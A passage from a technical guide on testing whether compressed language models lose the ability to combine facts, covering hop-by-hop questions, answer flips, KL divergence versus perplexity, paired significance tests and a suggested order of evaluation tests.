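where *o* stands for the original and *c* for the compressed model. The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. Starting with composition instead gives 16.0 points for composition and 3.2 for facts, so the engineer should choose one order and keep to it.

The two composition rates also come from slightly different sets of questions, because the compressed model gets fewer facts right. Suppose the 720 questions for which it gets both hops right are all among the original's 800. The original's composition rate on those 720 would then be between 56%, if it combined the hops correctly on all of the other 80, and 67%, if it did so on none of them. The compressed model's 40% is well below that range. In a real test, the engineer can compare the models on only the questions for which each gets both hops right.

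Without results for the original model, an engineer could easily blame compression for failures that were there before, because uncompressed models often fail to combine facts they know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined two uncompressed models' answers to MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. Llama-3-8B knew all the single facts for 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of them correctly, or 59%. On three-hop and four-hop questions, its rate was 41%. The older GPT-J-6B's rates were 44% on two-hop questions, 27% on three-hop and 19% on four-hop.

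### Guessing and shortcuts

All three questions should be open-ended, with no answer options listed. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models on the same questions with and without the options in the prompt, and found that they could often pick out an answer they could no longer produce. The loss on open-ended questions also varied by language. After Wanda removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

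On a multiple-choice test, guessing can hide much of the loss from compression. Suppose the composition rates of 60% for the original model and 40% for the compressed one came from questions with three options. After the correction for guessing described in the previous section, they become 40% and 10%, so the compressed model has kept a quarter of the original's ability rather than the two thirds that the raw rates suggest.

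A test can also be too hard to show any loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a two-hop task in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says which of them each of three other people shares a birth year with, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that when they had to answer immediately. Compression could hardly lower such a model's score, so an unchanged score would not show that compression had done no harm.

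Shortcuts are harder to spot. A model may associate "Imagine" with Yoko Ono without first identifying John Lennon as the performer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and checked each one for shortcuts by deleting part of it. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" was dropped for any model that still answered Yoko Ono when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed about 13% of the questions for Llama-3-8B.

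A compressed model that keeps a shortcut will seem to combine facts when it doesn't, and one that loses the shortcut will seem to have lost an ability the original never used. The engineer should therefore run the check on both the original and the compressed model, and drop any question that either can answer from the shortened version.

### Answering at once or after written reasoning

A model can answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, or it can first write that the performer was John Lennon and then answer. To answer immediately, it must find the bridge entity, Lennon, and use it without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. If it writes Lennon's name first, it can read the name back, and the rest is close to a single-hop question. *Physics of Language Models* treats the two abilities as independent. A model that covers two hops in each written step might get through twice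 as many hops in the same amount of writing as a model that covers only one.

The engineer should ask each combined question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. For the immediate answer, the prompt should ask for only the name, and the output should be limited to a few tokens. If the model normally reasons before answering, the engineer has to switch that off, or the test will measure written reasoning instead. For the written version, the token limit should leave ample room for reasoning, and the engineer should record whether the model named the right bridge entity. A wrong bridge entity indicates a failure at the first hop, while a wrong answer after the right bridge entity indicates a failure at the second.

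Which result matters depends on the product. If a compressed model fails only when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, users of a chatbot that writes out its reasoning may not notice. The same model would be a poor choice for filling in database fields, where it can output only the answer.

### Why removing layers might break the sequence

Biran and colleagues looked for the two steps inside Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded a model's internal values at one layer while it read a question, then inserted those values into another prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever they represented. In questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared on average at about layer 9 of 32, at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine". The final answer first appeared on average at about layer 14, at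 the last word of the question. The method found the bridge entity in only 46% of these questions, so the model may have answered some of the others by a different route.

On questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately, the bridge entity appeared later, at about layer 12. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity may appear only after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they took internal values from a later layer and fed them back into an earlier one, so that the layers between ran again. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the question. But they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so a fixed choice of layers would repair fewer. In Llama-2-13B, however, the bridge entity appeared no later on failed questions than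 on correct ones.

If this account is right, deleting layers could damage a model's ability to combine facts without removing the facts themselves. The pruned model might still have enough layers to look up either fact alone, but too few to look up one after the other. This remains a hypothesis, because no published study seems to have deleted layers and then tested two-hop questions for which the pruned model could still answer each single-fact question correctly.

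The indirect evidence is mixed. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that its models look up one bridge entity after another in successive layers, so more hops require more layers. But those models were trained specifically on multi-hop questions. Liu and colleagues saw the expected order, with the bridge entity before the answer, on MQuAKE's two-hop questions but not on longer ones. In Llama-3-8B, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant ones.

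*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that models don't use their later layers more for questions with more hops. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that this result averages over all the tokens in the generated answers. If a model needs extra depth at only one or two tokens, the average could miss it, much as perplexity can miss a decisive token.

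Letting a pruned model write out its reasoning can help show whether it fails multi-hop questions only because it has too few layers. Each new token is processed from the first layer, so a model with only that problem should recover once it writes down the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. If it still fails, the cause is probably something other than the missing layers.

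### Quantized models on two-hop facts

The closest published test to the hop-by-hop procedure comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models on TwoHop-Fact, which has separate prompts for each hop and for the combination. The models had to complete sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", so they answered at once. The table gives accuracy in percent for the originals and some of the 4-bit versions:

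| Model | First hop | Second hop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 25.0 | 39.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 22.3 | 37.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 22.1 | 38.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 35.2 | 40.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ | 32.2 | 45.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | 24.7 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.8 | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, AWQ | 22.4 | 37.8 | 19.6 |

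Wang and colleagues report that quantization lowered first-hop accuracy by as much as 30% and second-hop accuracy by about 4% on average, both in relative terms. The 14-billion-weight model with AWQ, for example, lost 30% of its first-hop accuracy, or 10.5 percentage points. The Qwen models lost at most 2.9 points on the combined questions, and the researchers consider the overall damage modest.

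Combined accuracy closely followed first-hop accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the models mostly lost facts and kept their ability to combine them. But the combined scores can't confirm this, because they include questions for which a model didn't know one or both hops. In the 14-billion-weight model with AWQ, first-hop accuracy fell much further than combined accuracy. Either the model mostly lost facts that it hadn't been able to combine, or it answered some combined questions through shortcuts.

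The Llama results look unreliable. The AWQ version scored more than four times as high as the original on the combined questions, and rounding a model's weights can't plausibly add to its knowledge. On LRE, a test of single facts, the original scored 77.6%, higher than all its quantized versions. The original's low scores on TwoHop-Fact therefore probably reflect a problem with the test setup, such as how the prompts were prepared. The results for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model are similarly contradictory. With 4-bit GPTQ, its LRE score fell from 73.1% to 25.2%, but its second-hop score on TwoHop-Fact rose. The Qwen2.5-7B results have no such anomalies and show small losses on all three kinds of question.

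### Compressed DeepSeek-R1 models on MuSiQue

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested models that reason in writing. They compressed DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and several smaller models distilled from it. One of their tests was MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions combine several single-hop ones. The models got no documents, so they had to recall the facts, but they could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, and the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

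| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2.51 bits | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.58 bits | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 4-bit GPTQ | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 3-bit GPTQ | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, half of weights removed | 6.7 | 13.5 |

The full R1 model lost little performance even below 3 bits, partly because the quantization method kept its most sensitive parts at higher precision. The 70-billion-weight model retained most of its performance at 4 bits. Removing half of its weights with SparseGPT halved its exact-match score, and 3-bit GPTQ lowered it slightly more.

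The test used only 100 questions, so the standard error of a 13% score is over 3 points, and the difference between 13.3% and 10.3% could be chance. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored just 2.7% before any further compression and 2.3% after pruning removed half of its weights. Its score on this test was already too low to fall much, but the same pruning cut its score on the AIME competition problems from 64.4% to 25.6%.

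Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses on MuSiQue to missing knowledge. The 70-billion-weight model's MuSiQue score collapsed as they increased pruning from 30% to 40% of its weights, earlier than its score on AIME, which requires less stored knowledge. They conclude that the number of weights affects a model's memory more than its reasoning, and recommend quantization over pruning for tasks that depend on knowledge. The 3-bit result doesn't fit this explanation well, because quantization keeps every weight.

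In another experiment, the distilled 7-billion-weight Qwen model received ten retrieved passages per question. Its F1 score rose from 3.6 to 13.5, above the 32-billion-weight model's 11.0 without passages. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the smaller model lost knowledge but did not clearly lose any multi-hop reasoning ability. The improvement does show that the smaller model lacked facts. But the larger model didn't receive the same passages, so the comparison can't show whether the two models combine facts equally well. Even with the passages, the smaller model matched the exact answer only 2% of the time. Asking the single-hop questions separately would have been a more direct test.

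### Solutions with more steps

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Quantization Trap* that rounding errors build up over the steps of a solution. Their paper is mostly about energy use, but it also reports accuracy on GSM8K and MathQA. They call these tests multi-hop, although the problems require a series of calculations rather than a series of remembered facts.

Mistral-7B scored 43.1% on GSM8K at 16 bits, 40.7% with 4-bit AWQ and 39.4% with another 4-bit format. In a breakdown by number of steps, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 53.4% on problems with one or two steps, a relative loss of 7%, and from 43.0% to 38.0% on problems with three or four, a relative loss of 12%. On longer problems, the original model scored under 20%, and quantization did not visibly lower accuracy.

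Han and colleagues call this direct proof that errors accumulate. The result is consistent with the compounding of small errors described earlier, but the losses of 4 and 5 points differ by less than the sampling error for groups of 427 and 663 problems. The test also doesn't measure accuracy on single steps, so it can't distinguish worse arithmetic from worse chaining of steps.

Larger models showed little or no loss at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-14B's score on GSM8K rose from 76.9% to 80.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's went from 91.9% to 91.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that rounding noise sometimes stops a large model from repeating a mistake. Uneven test conditions seem a more likely explanation. The 32-billion-weight model scored only 71.0% at 16 bits, below the 14-billion-weight one, and the 4-bit version of the largest model scored 91.7% on one set of graphics processors and 78.5% on another. With unexplained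 differences this large, a gain or loss of 3 points is weak evidence about the effect of quantization.

### Several solved tasks in one prompt

Combining tasks can also mean putting several unrelated ones in the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each task alone, then gave it several of them in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond science questions, every model lost accuracy. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about 7 points with ten questions in the prompt, and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost the most.

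The gap was also large when the researchers used all the GPQA-Diamond questions, six at a time. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 49.1% to 23.6%. In the most even comparison, between two models of the same design and size, Qwen3-8B with its developer's own training lost 5.3 points, while the version trained on R1's reasoning lost 12.6.

The cause appears to be shorter reasoning. In the typical fit across models and datasets, the number of reasoning tokens per task was proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power –0.54. With ten tasks, each gets about 29% of the reasoning tokens it would get alone. Performance fell most on tasks that normally need long reasoning. It did not decline on short factual questions or the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, which need little reasoning.

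These results don't show that distillation in general weakens composition. The smaller Qwen3 models were also distilled, from larger Qwen3 models, and they lost less. The researchers also didn't compare the R1 students with their teacher, and the tasks were independent, so the models never had to use one answer to find another. The main lesson for engineers is to put each single-hop and combined question in its own prompt, because putting several questions in one prompt can itself lower the score. If users often send several questions together, that case needs a separate test.

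### Facts and skills in on-policy distillation

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from composition more cleanly than any test with real-world questions could. Their "facts" were 25 random tables, each of which gives an output digit for every pair of input digits. Nothing but memory can supply an entry, because the tables follow no rule. Their compositional skill was the ability to apply tables in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the previous result, while a tree has separate branches that the model must work out and then join:

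$$\text{chain: }((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d\qquad\qquad \text{tree: }(a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d).$$

Each student had already learned 20 tables and how to follow chains, but could solve hardly any trees. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and another could also solve trees. Distillation trained each student to match a teacher of the same size, using reverse KL divergence on text the student wrote. The main tests used seven operations per problem, and the models wrote out every step.

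The students learned the skill but few of the facts. Averaged over four models, students of the tree-solving teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to pass on. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered only 13.1% of single-step questions about those tables and 0.5% of chained ones.

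Reverse KL explains most of the difference, because it hardly penalizes a student for giving the right digit almost no probability. With forward KL, accuracy on the new facts rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The mid-training study by He and colleagues also found that reverse KL helped reasoning more and recall less than forward KL.

A smaller test with real questions gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics rose from 17.4% to 23.9% after distillation from a mathematics teacher model that scored 43.8%. After distillation from a teacher that scored 84.6% on a set of recent facts, the student's score on those facts fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.6%.

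Because teacher and student were the same size, the study can't show what a model loses when distillation makes it smaller. It does suggest that engineers shouldn't expect on-policy distillation, at least with reverse KL, to restore facts missing from a pruned model. The written steps can also help diagnose failures. Students that lacked facts kept the right order but wrote wrong values, while students that lacked the skill recalled every table correctly but applied them in the wrong order.

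### Which studies also measured perplexity

The studies of TwoHop-Fact, MuSiQue, the Quantization Trap and tasks sharing a prompt report accuracy but not perplexity for the same models. Zhang and colleagues criticize the field's reliance on perplexity but don't measure it. So none of these four studies can show that perplexity missed a loss of compositional reasoning.

Some studies do report both perplexity and reasoning scores for the same compressed models, but they test reasoning on mathematics or financial calculations. Von Rad and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both found cases, described earlier, in which the model with the better perplexity reasoned worse. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports a counterexample, in which perplexity and GSM8K scores began to worsen together as layers were deleted from Llama-2-70B. Perplexity was therefore a better warning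 of the decline in GSM8K scores than MMLU scores, which changed little at first.

Tang and Yang come closest to measuring likelihood and composition together, although they didn't compress anything. They measured the probability their students gave to correct worked solutions, which should favour a likelihood score because the scored text is the task itself. Two Qwen3-4B students, both trained on their own text, solved almost the same share of unfamiliar trees, 76.8% with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. Yet their average negative log-probabilities were 1.77 and 1.15 bits per solution, so the typical probability of a complete correct solution was 29% for the reverse-KL student and 45% for the forward-KL student. Judged by likelihood alone, the forward-KL student would have seemed clearly better at solving trees.

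No published study seems to report both perplexity and hop-by-hop scores for the same compressed models, so the direct evidence that perplexity can miss a loss of reasoning comes from calculation tasks. It is still unknown whether perplexity also misses a loss in the ability to combine remembered facts.

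## Comparing a compressed model with its original, answer by answer

The hop-by-hop test gives both models the same questions and records each answer. Engineers can do this with any test, and it is worth doing because the compressed model can get the same score as the original while giving different answers.

If the original and the compressed model each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, they may have anywhere from 200 to 600 right answers in common. *The Illusion of Equivalency* gives the general rule that if both models have accuracy α, the share of questions both get right lies between 2α – 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. With only 200 in common, the compressed model has lost 400 of the original's right answers and gained 400 others, a change users would notice even though the score is the same.

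### Counting flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. An answer flips when it goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression, and the flip rate is the share of all questions whose answers flip. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count. Including them would raise the rates by about a fifth on HellaSwag and two fifths on MMLU.

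The researchers quantized chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, to 8 or 4 bits. They used GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and the bitsandbytes library. They also tested quantized Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. In smaller tests, they tried Wanda pruning, deleting the last layers, and SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns from each table of weights.

Across seven tests, every quantization method kept average accuracy within 2 points of the original's. The 8-bit version of GPTQ flipped only about 1% of answers, but the other methods often flipped 5% or more, up to 13.6%. Flips were more common when the model had to write a solution in several steps. With bitsandbytes, 10% to 25% of GSM8K answers flipped, compared with 2% to 4% on the easier TriviaQA.

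*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of other models' replies, before and after rounding its weights to 4 bits. After rounding, 94 decisions changed from correct to wrong and 96 from wrong to correct, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points even though 6.4% of decisions had flipped.

Losses and gains roughly balance, even though a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama-2-70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a disturbance of the same size changes a larger share of the wrong answers. After 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2%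 of its wrong ones. If it had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would have lost 30 of them and changed 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, the gain would be about 26 and the flip rate 5.6%, the rate the researchers found.

Adding random noise to a model's weights has much the same effect as compressing it. When Dutta and colleagues added a little noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 49.0%, and 8.2% of its answers flipped. So when a compressed model correctly answers a question that the original got wrong, that is no evidence that compression improved the model.

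### Do flips matter if the score is the same?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is supposed to imitate its original, so evaluators should measure its distance from the original as well as its ability. They propose two measures of distance, flips and KL divergence, which rank compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU.

To check whether flips affect users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the models' replies out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The flip rate on MMLU had a rank correlation of –0.75 with the MT-Bench score, compared with only 0.36 for MMLU accuracy.

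That is good evidence that flips are a warning sign, but the ratings are noisy. SmoothQuant raised Llama-2-13B's rating from 6.52 to 6.86, even though it changed 9% of the model's right answers on MMLU and 17% of its wrong ones. The researchers attribute such gains to inaccurate ratings by GPT-4. If inaccuracy can produce a gain of a third of a point, it could also account for part of the losses.

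The researchers also read replies from Llama-2-70B. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954. They present ten of about 30 examples with similar problems, so the examples show what the damage looks like but not how common it is.

### The statistics that llama.cpp prints

An engineer can make a similar comparison token by token, without test questions. When llama.cpp calculates KL divergence, it also reports how the probability of the correct token changed at each position and how often both models have the same most probable token. The table shows these results for three quantized versions of Llama 3 8B on WikiText. Changes in probability are in percentage points.

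| Statistic | 8-bit (q8_0) | 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 2-bit (q2_K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | 0.04% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.0014 | 0.031 | 0.445 |
| Same most probable token | 97.7% | 91.9% | 71.1% |
| Mean change, correct token | –0.02 | –0.6 | –9.1 |
| Worst 1 token in 100 | –3.7 or worse | –19.6 or worse | –87.2 or worse |
| Best 1 token in 100 | +3.5 or better | +12.1 or better | +25.9 or better |
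| Worst 1 token in 1,000 | –6.6 or worse | –56.1 or worse | –98.9 or worse |
| Best 1 token in 1,000 | +6.4 or better | +27.1 or better | +50.0 or better |

The 4-bit version's perplexity is only 2.8% higher than the original's, an increase many engineers would accept, but its most probable token differs from the original's at 8.1% of positions. Many of those differences are harmless, since two words may be almost equally suitable. The drops in the correct token's probability at the worst thousandth of positions are harder to dismiss. A correct token that loses 56 percentage points had a probability of at least 0.56 in the original and has at most 0.44 now. If that token is an intermediate result, the compressed model may well write a different result.

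llama.cpp's documentation suggests comparing the two ends of the distribution to tell noise from real loss. If gains and losses are about equally large, quantization has mostly added noise. If the losses are much larger, the model has become worse at predicting the text. The 8-bit version is nearly symmetric. In the 4-bit version, the worst losses are about twice the size of the best gains, and in the 2-bit version the mean has fallen by 9 points as well.

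This check needs care because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 but can lose up to 0.95. Large disturbances to the scores that a model converts into probabilities therefore produce lopsided probability changes, even when the scores shift equally in both directions. An engineer should also look at the mean change, and treat a lopsided distribution with a mean near zero as a reason for further testing, not as proof of loss.

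#### Perplexity and KL divergence in the same table

llama.cpp lists more than 40 compressed versions of Llama 3 8B in order of KL divergence, and perplexity puts them in nearly the same order. The exceptions are small. A 3-bit version has a perplexity of 6.67, slightly better than two 4-bit versions at 6.68 and 6.70, but its KL divergence is slightly worse than theirs.

The measures agree because WikiText evidently resembles text sampled from this model. For such text, as described earlier, the logarithm of perplexity should rise by the mean KL divergence. At 4 bits it rises by 0.028, and the KL divergence is 0.031. At 2 bits it rises by 0.448, and the KL divergence is 0.445.

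The two measures do differ at 8 bits, where the logarithm of perplexity rises by only 0.0004 and the KL divergence is 0.0014. But part of that divergence comes from the measurement, because llama.cpp saves the original's output in a compact form. Comparing the original with its own saved output gives a divergence of 0.0006. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports a larger effect from converting two models' outputs to a coarser 16-bit format before comparing them, which changed the KL divergence of 8-bit versions by 31% to 124%. Small KL figures are comparable only if the same program produced them at the same precision.

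### Does KL divergence predict lost accuracy better than perplexity?

The most direct test so far gives KL divergence no advantage. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, collected 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialized in programming. They ran each version on tests of programming, mathematics, following instructions and calling other programs, then compared the average score with KL divergence and perplexity on WikiText. A rank correlation of –1 would be ideal:

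| Versions compared | Qwen, KL | Qwen, perplexity | Devstral, KL | Devstral, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | –0.72 | –0.68 | –0.86 | –0.87 |
| Closest to the original | 0.00 | 0.09 | –0.24 | –0.25 |

Both measures identify badly damaged versions. Neither ranks the mildly compressed ones, which are the ones an engineer would actually choose between.

The researchers chose the boundary of the "closest" group partly because the correlation inside it was not significant, so that result is somewhat circular. They therefore repeated the analysis with every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations for KL divergence were –0.07 and –0.23. Each group contains only about 20 versions with nearly equal scores, so noise in the tests could still hide a moderate relation.

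Flips help explain the failure. The change in score is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions. If 100 of 1,000 answers flip and 40 of those are gains, the score falls by 2 points. If 50 are gains, it doesn't change. Nikolić and colleagues found that, among the versions closest to the original, KL divergence correlated with the number of flips (rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but only weakly with the share that were gains.

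*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence from the original on GSM8K solutions (0.10) and changed the most probable token about equally often. The copy pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points below the original on GSM8K, while the copy pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points above it.

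Felicio also found that KL figures from different texts are hard to compare. Within one model and text, KL divergence almost always ranked copies correctly by how many of their most probable tokens had changed. Across different models and texts, it put 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, total variation is 0.2. Averaged over a text, total variation was usually close to the share of positions where the most probable token changed, so it is easier to interpret than KL divergence.

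Accuracy can stay almost the same even when total variation is large. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured total variation at the end of each question, just before the answer. For a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B, it averaged 0.56 on PIQA, meaning that on average more than half of the probability had moved to other tokens. But only 4.8% of the answers flipped, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. Most of the movement evidently didn't change which of the two listed answers ranked higher.

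Other researchers have more confidence in KL divergence. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence across seven mildly quantized models, and they use this relation to decide how many bits each layer needs. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) treats KL divergence as more reliable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy at 4 bits, where differences in accuracy are often too small to measure well. These findings are compatible with those of Nikolić and colleagues, because accuracy can follow KL divergence over a wide enough range even if KL divergence can't rank two versions that are half a point apart.

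*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) covers methods that also round the intermediate values. Perplexity usually ranked these methods correctly but understated the damage, especially for rare facts and for finding information in the prompt. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B with nearly equal perplexity differed by 11 points on TriviaQA.

KL divergence is therefore useful for estimating how much a model has changed. To find out whether the changes did harm, an engineer has to count separately how many correct answers the model lost and how many it gained.

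### Testing whether a loss is real

Suppose a compressed model loses 80 answers on a test of 1,000 questions and gains 50. Its score falls by 3 points. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the engineer needs only the 130 flips, because the other 870 questions don't favour either model. If compression did no harm overall, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The difference between losses and gains would then have a standard error of √130, or 11.4 questions, so the observed difference is

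$$\frac{80-50}{\sqrt{80+50}}\approx 2.6$$

standard errors. The chance of at least 80 losses in 130 fair tosses is about half a percent, so the fall is very probably real.

An engineer who had only the two scores, say 60% and 57%, would have to treat them as results from separate samples of questions. The standard error of the difference would then be about 2.2 points instead of 1.14, so the 3-point drop would be only 1.4 standard errors, which many people would dismiss as noise. The paired calculation is more sensitive because both models answer the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out.

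The statistician Quinn McNemar described this kind of test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to compressed language models, using exact coin-toss probabilities and looking only for losses. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six sets of tests. The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this bad if the change did no harm:

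| Change to the model or its setup | Flips | Change in accuracy, points | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same run repeated) | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different graphics processors | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and KV cache | 9.0% | –0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | –1.73 | below 0.00001 |

Repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the answers, although the program always picked the most probable token. Computers round long sums, and adding the numbers in a different order can change the rounding enough to reverse a near tie between tokens. Kübler and colleagues criticize Dutta and colleagues for overlooking this effect, and the table supports their wider objection to judging a model by its flip rate. The FP8 version and the version with an 8-bit KV cache flipped almost equally often, but only the second had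 a detectable loss.

Harmless flips still make a real loss harder to detect. If the model in the earlier example had lost 230 answers and gained 200, its score would also have fallen by 3 points, but the fall would be only 1.4 standard errors. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the test can miss a small loss when there are too few questions. With 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%, for example, the standard error is 1 point, so the test would usually miss a real loss of 1 point.

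Large tests take a lot of computation, but many of their questions never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times, with slight randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. Without most of these questions, the test would still have included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit quantization. The shortened test is suitable only for comparing the two models, because its scores don't match published MMLU-Pro results.

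### When a difference is not damage

The original model may have got a lost answer right by luck in a near tie, or the compressed model may have answered correctly in a format that the marking program doesn't recognize. Reading the 80 lost answers takes an hour or two and shows which kinds are common. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports lost answers, gained answers and the net change separately for each compressed model, which makes this check easy to start.

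For some uses, any change matters, even from one wrong answer to another. For example, a company may have stored the original model's answers and need the new model to reproduce them. The company should count every changed answer, because the new model can score well and still answer differently from the original.

A distilled student may differ from its teacher because it has improved. If its developers also trained it on mathematics, every problem that it solves and the teacher doesn't is a flip, and its probabilities may move further from the teacher's as it gets better. The total number of flips and the KL divergence are therefore poor measures of such a student's quality. The questions that only the teacher answers correctly are still worth examining, because they show what the extra training made worse.

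KL divergence shares perplexity's main weakness, since both models read supplied text. Felicio notes that her statistics don't measure how changed tokens add up when a model writes freely. Nikolić and colleagues also tried scoring only the replies in conversations, but by default the original model had written those replies, so the quantized model never had to continue from its own mistakes. In the hybrid students described earlier, the lowest KL divergence didn't coincide with the best average score. Counting flips has the same weakness as KL divergence when the test ranks listed answers by likelihood. To include the effect of a model's own mistakes, the engineer has to count flips on answers that each model wrote itself.

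## Choosing the full set of tests and an acceptance rule

Counting lost and gained answers shows whether compression did harm on one test. The engineer still has to decide which tests to run and how large a loss to accept, preferably before seeing any results, because it is easy to find excuses for a favourite model afterward.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

The table lists the tests roughly in order of the effort they take, so an engineer can stop at the first clear failure and save the most demanding tests for models that might pass. The engineer also needs to run every test on the original model, with the same prompts and settings.

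| Test | Failure it can reveal | What to run | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and KL divergence | Broad damage, such as a failed 2-bit conversion | Two or three texts unrelated to the calibration text | A good result proves little |
| Short written answers | Lost facts, bad arithmetic | TriviaQA or PopQA without answer options; one-digit sums | ARC-Easy is saturated, with large models near 98% |
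| Long reasoning and code | Errors that build up over many steps; endless repetition | Recent AIME problems; LiveCodeBench | GSM8K and HumanEval are saturated for strong models |
| Multi-hop questions | Known facts that the model no longer combines | MuSiQue; hop-by-hop questions | Weak models score near zero on MuSiQue |
| Retrieval from long inputs | Details lost from a fixed-size memory or a rounded KV cache | RULER, at the longest inputs users send | Short inputs are too easy |
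| Instructions and format | Ignored limits; invalid JSON | IFBench; the product's own format checks | IFBench has only 300 prompts, so small losses don't show |
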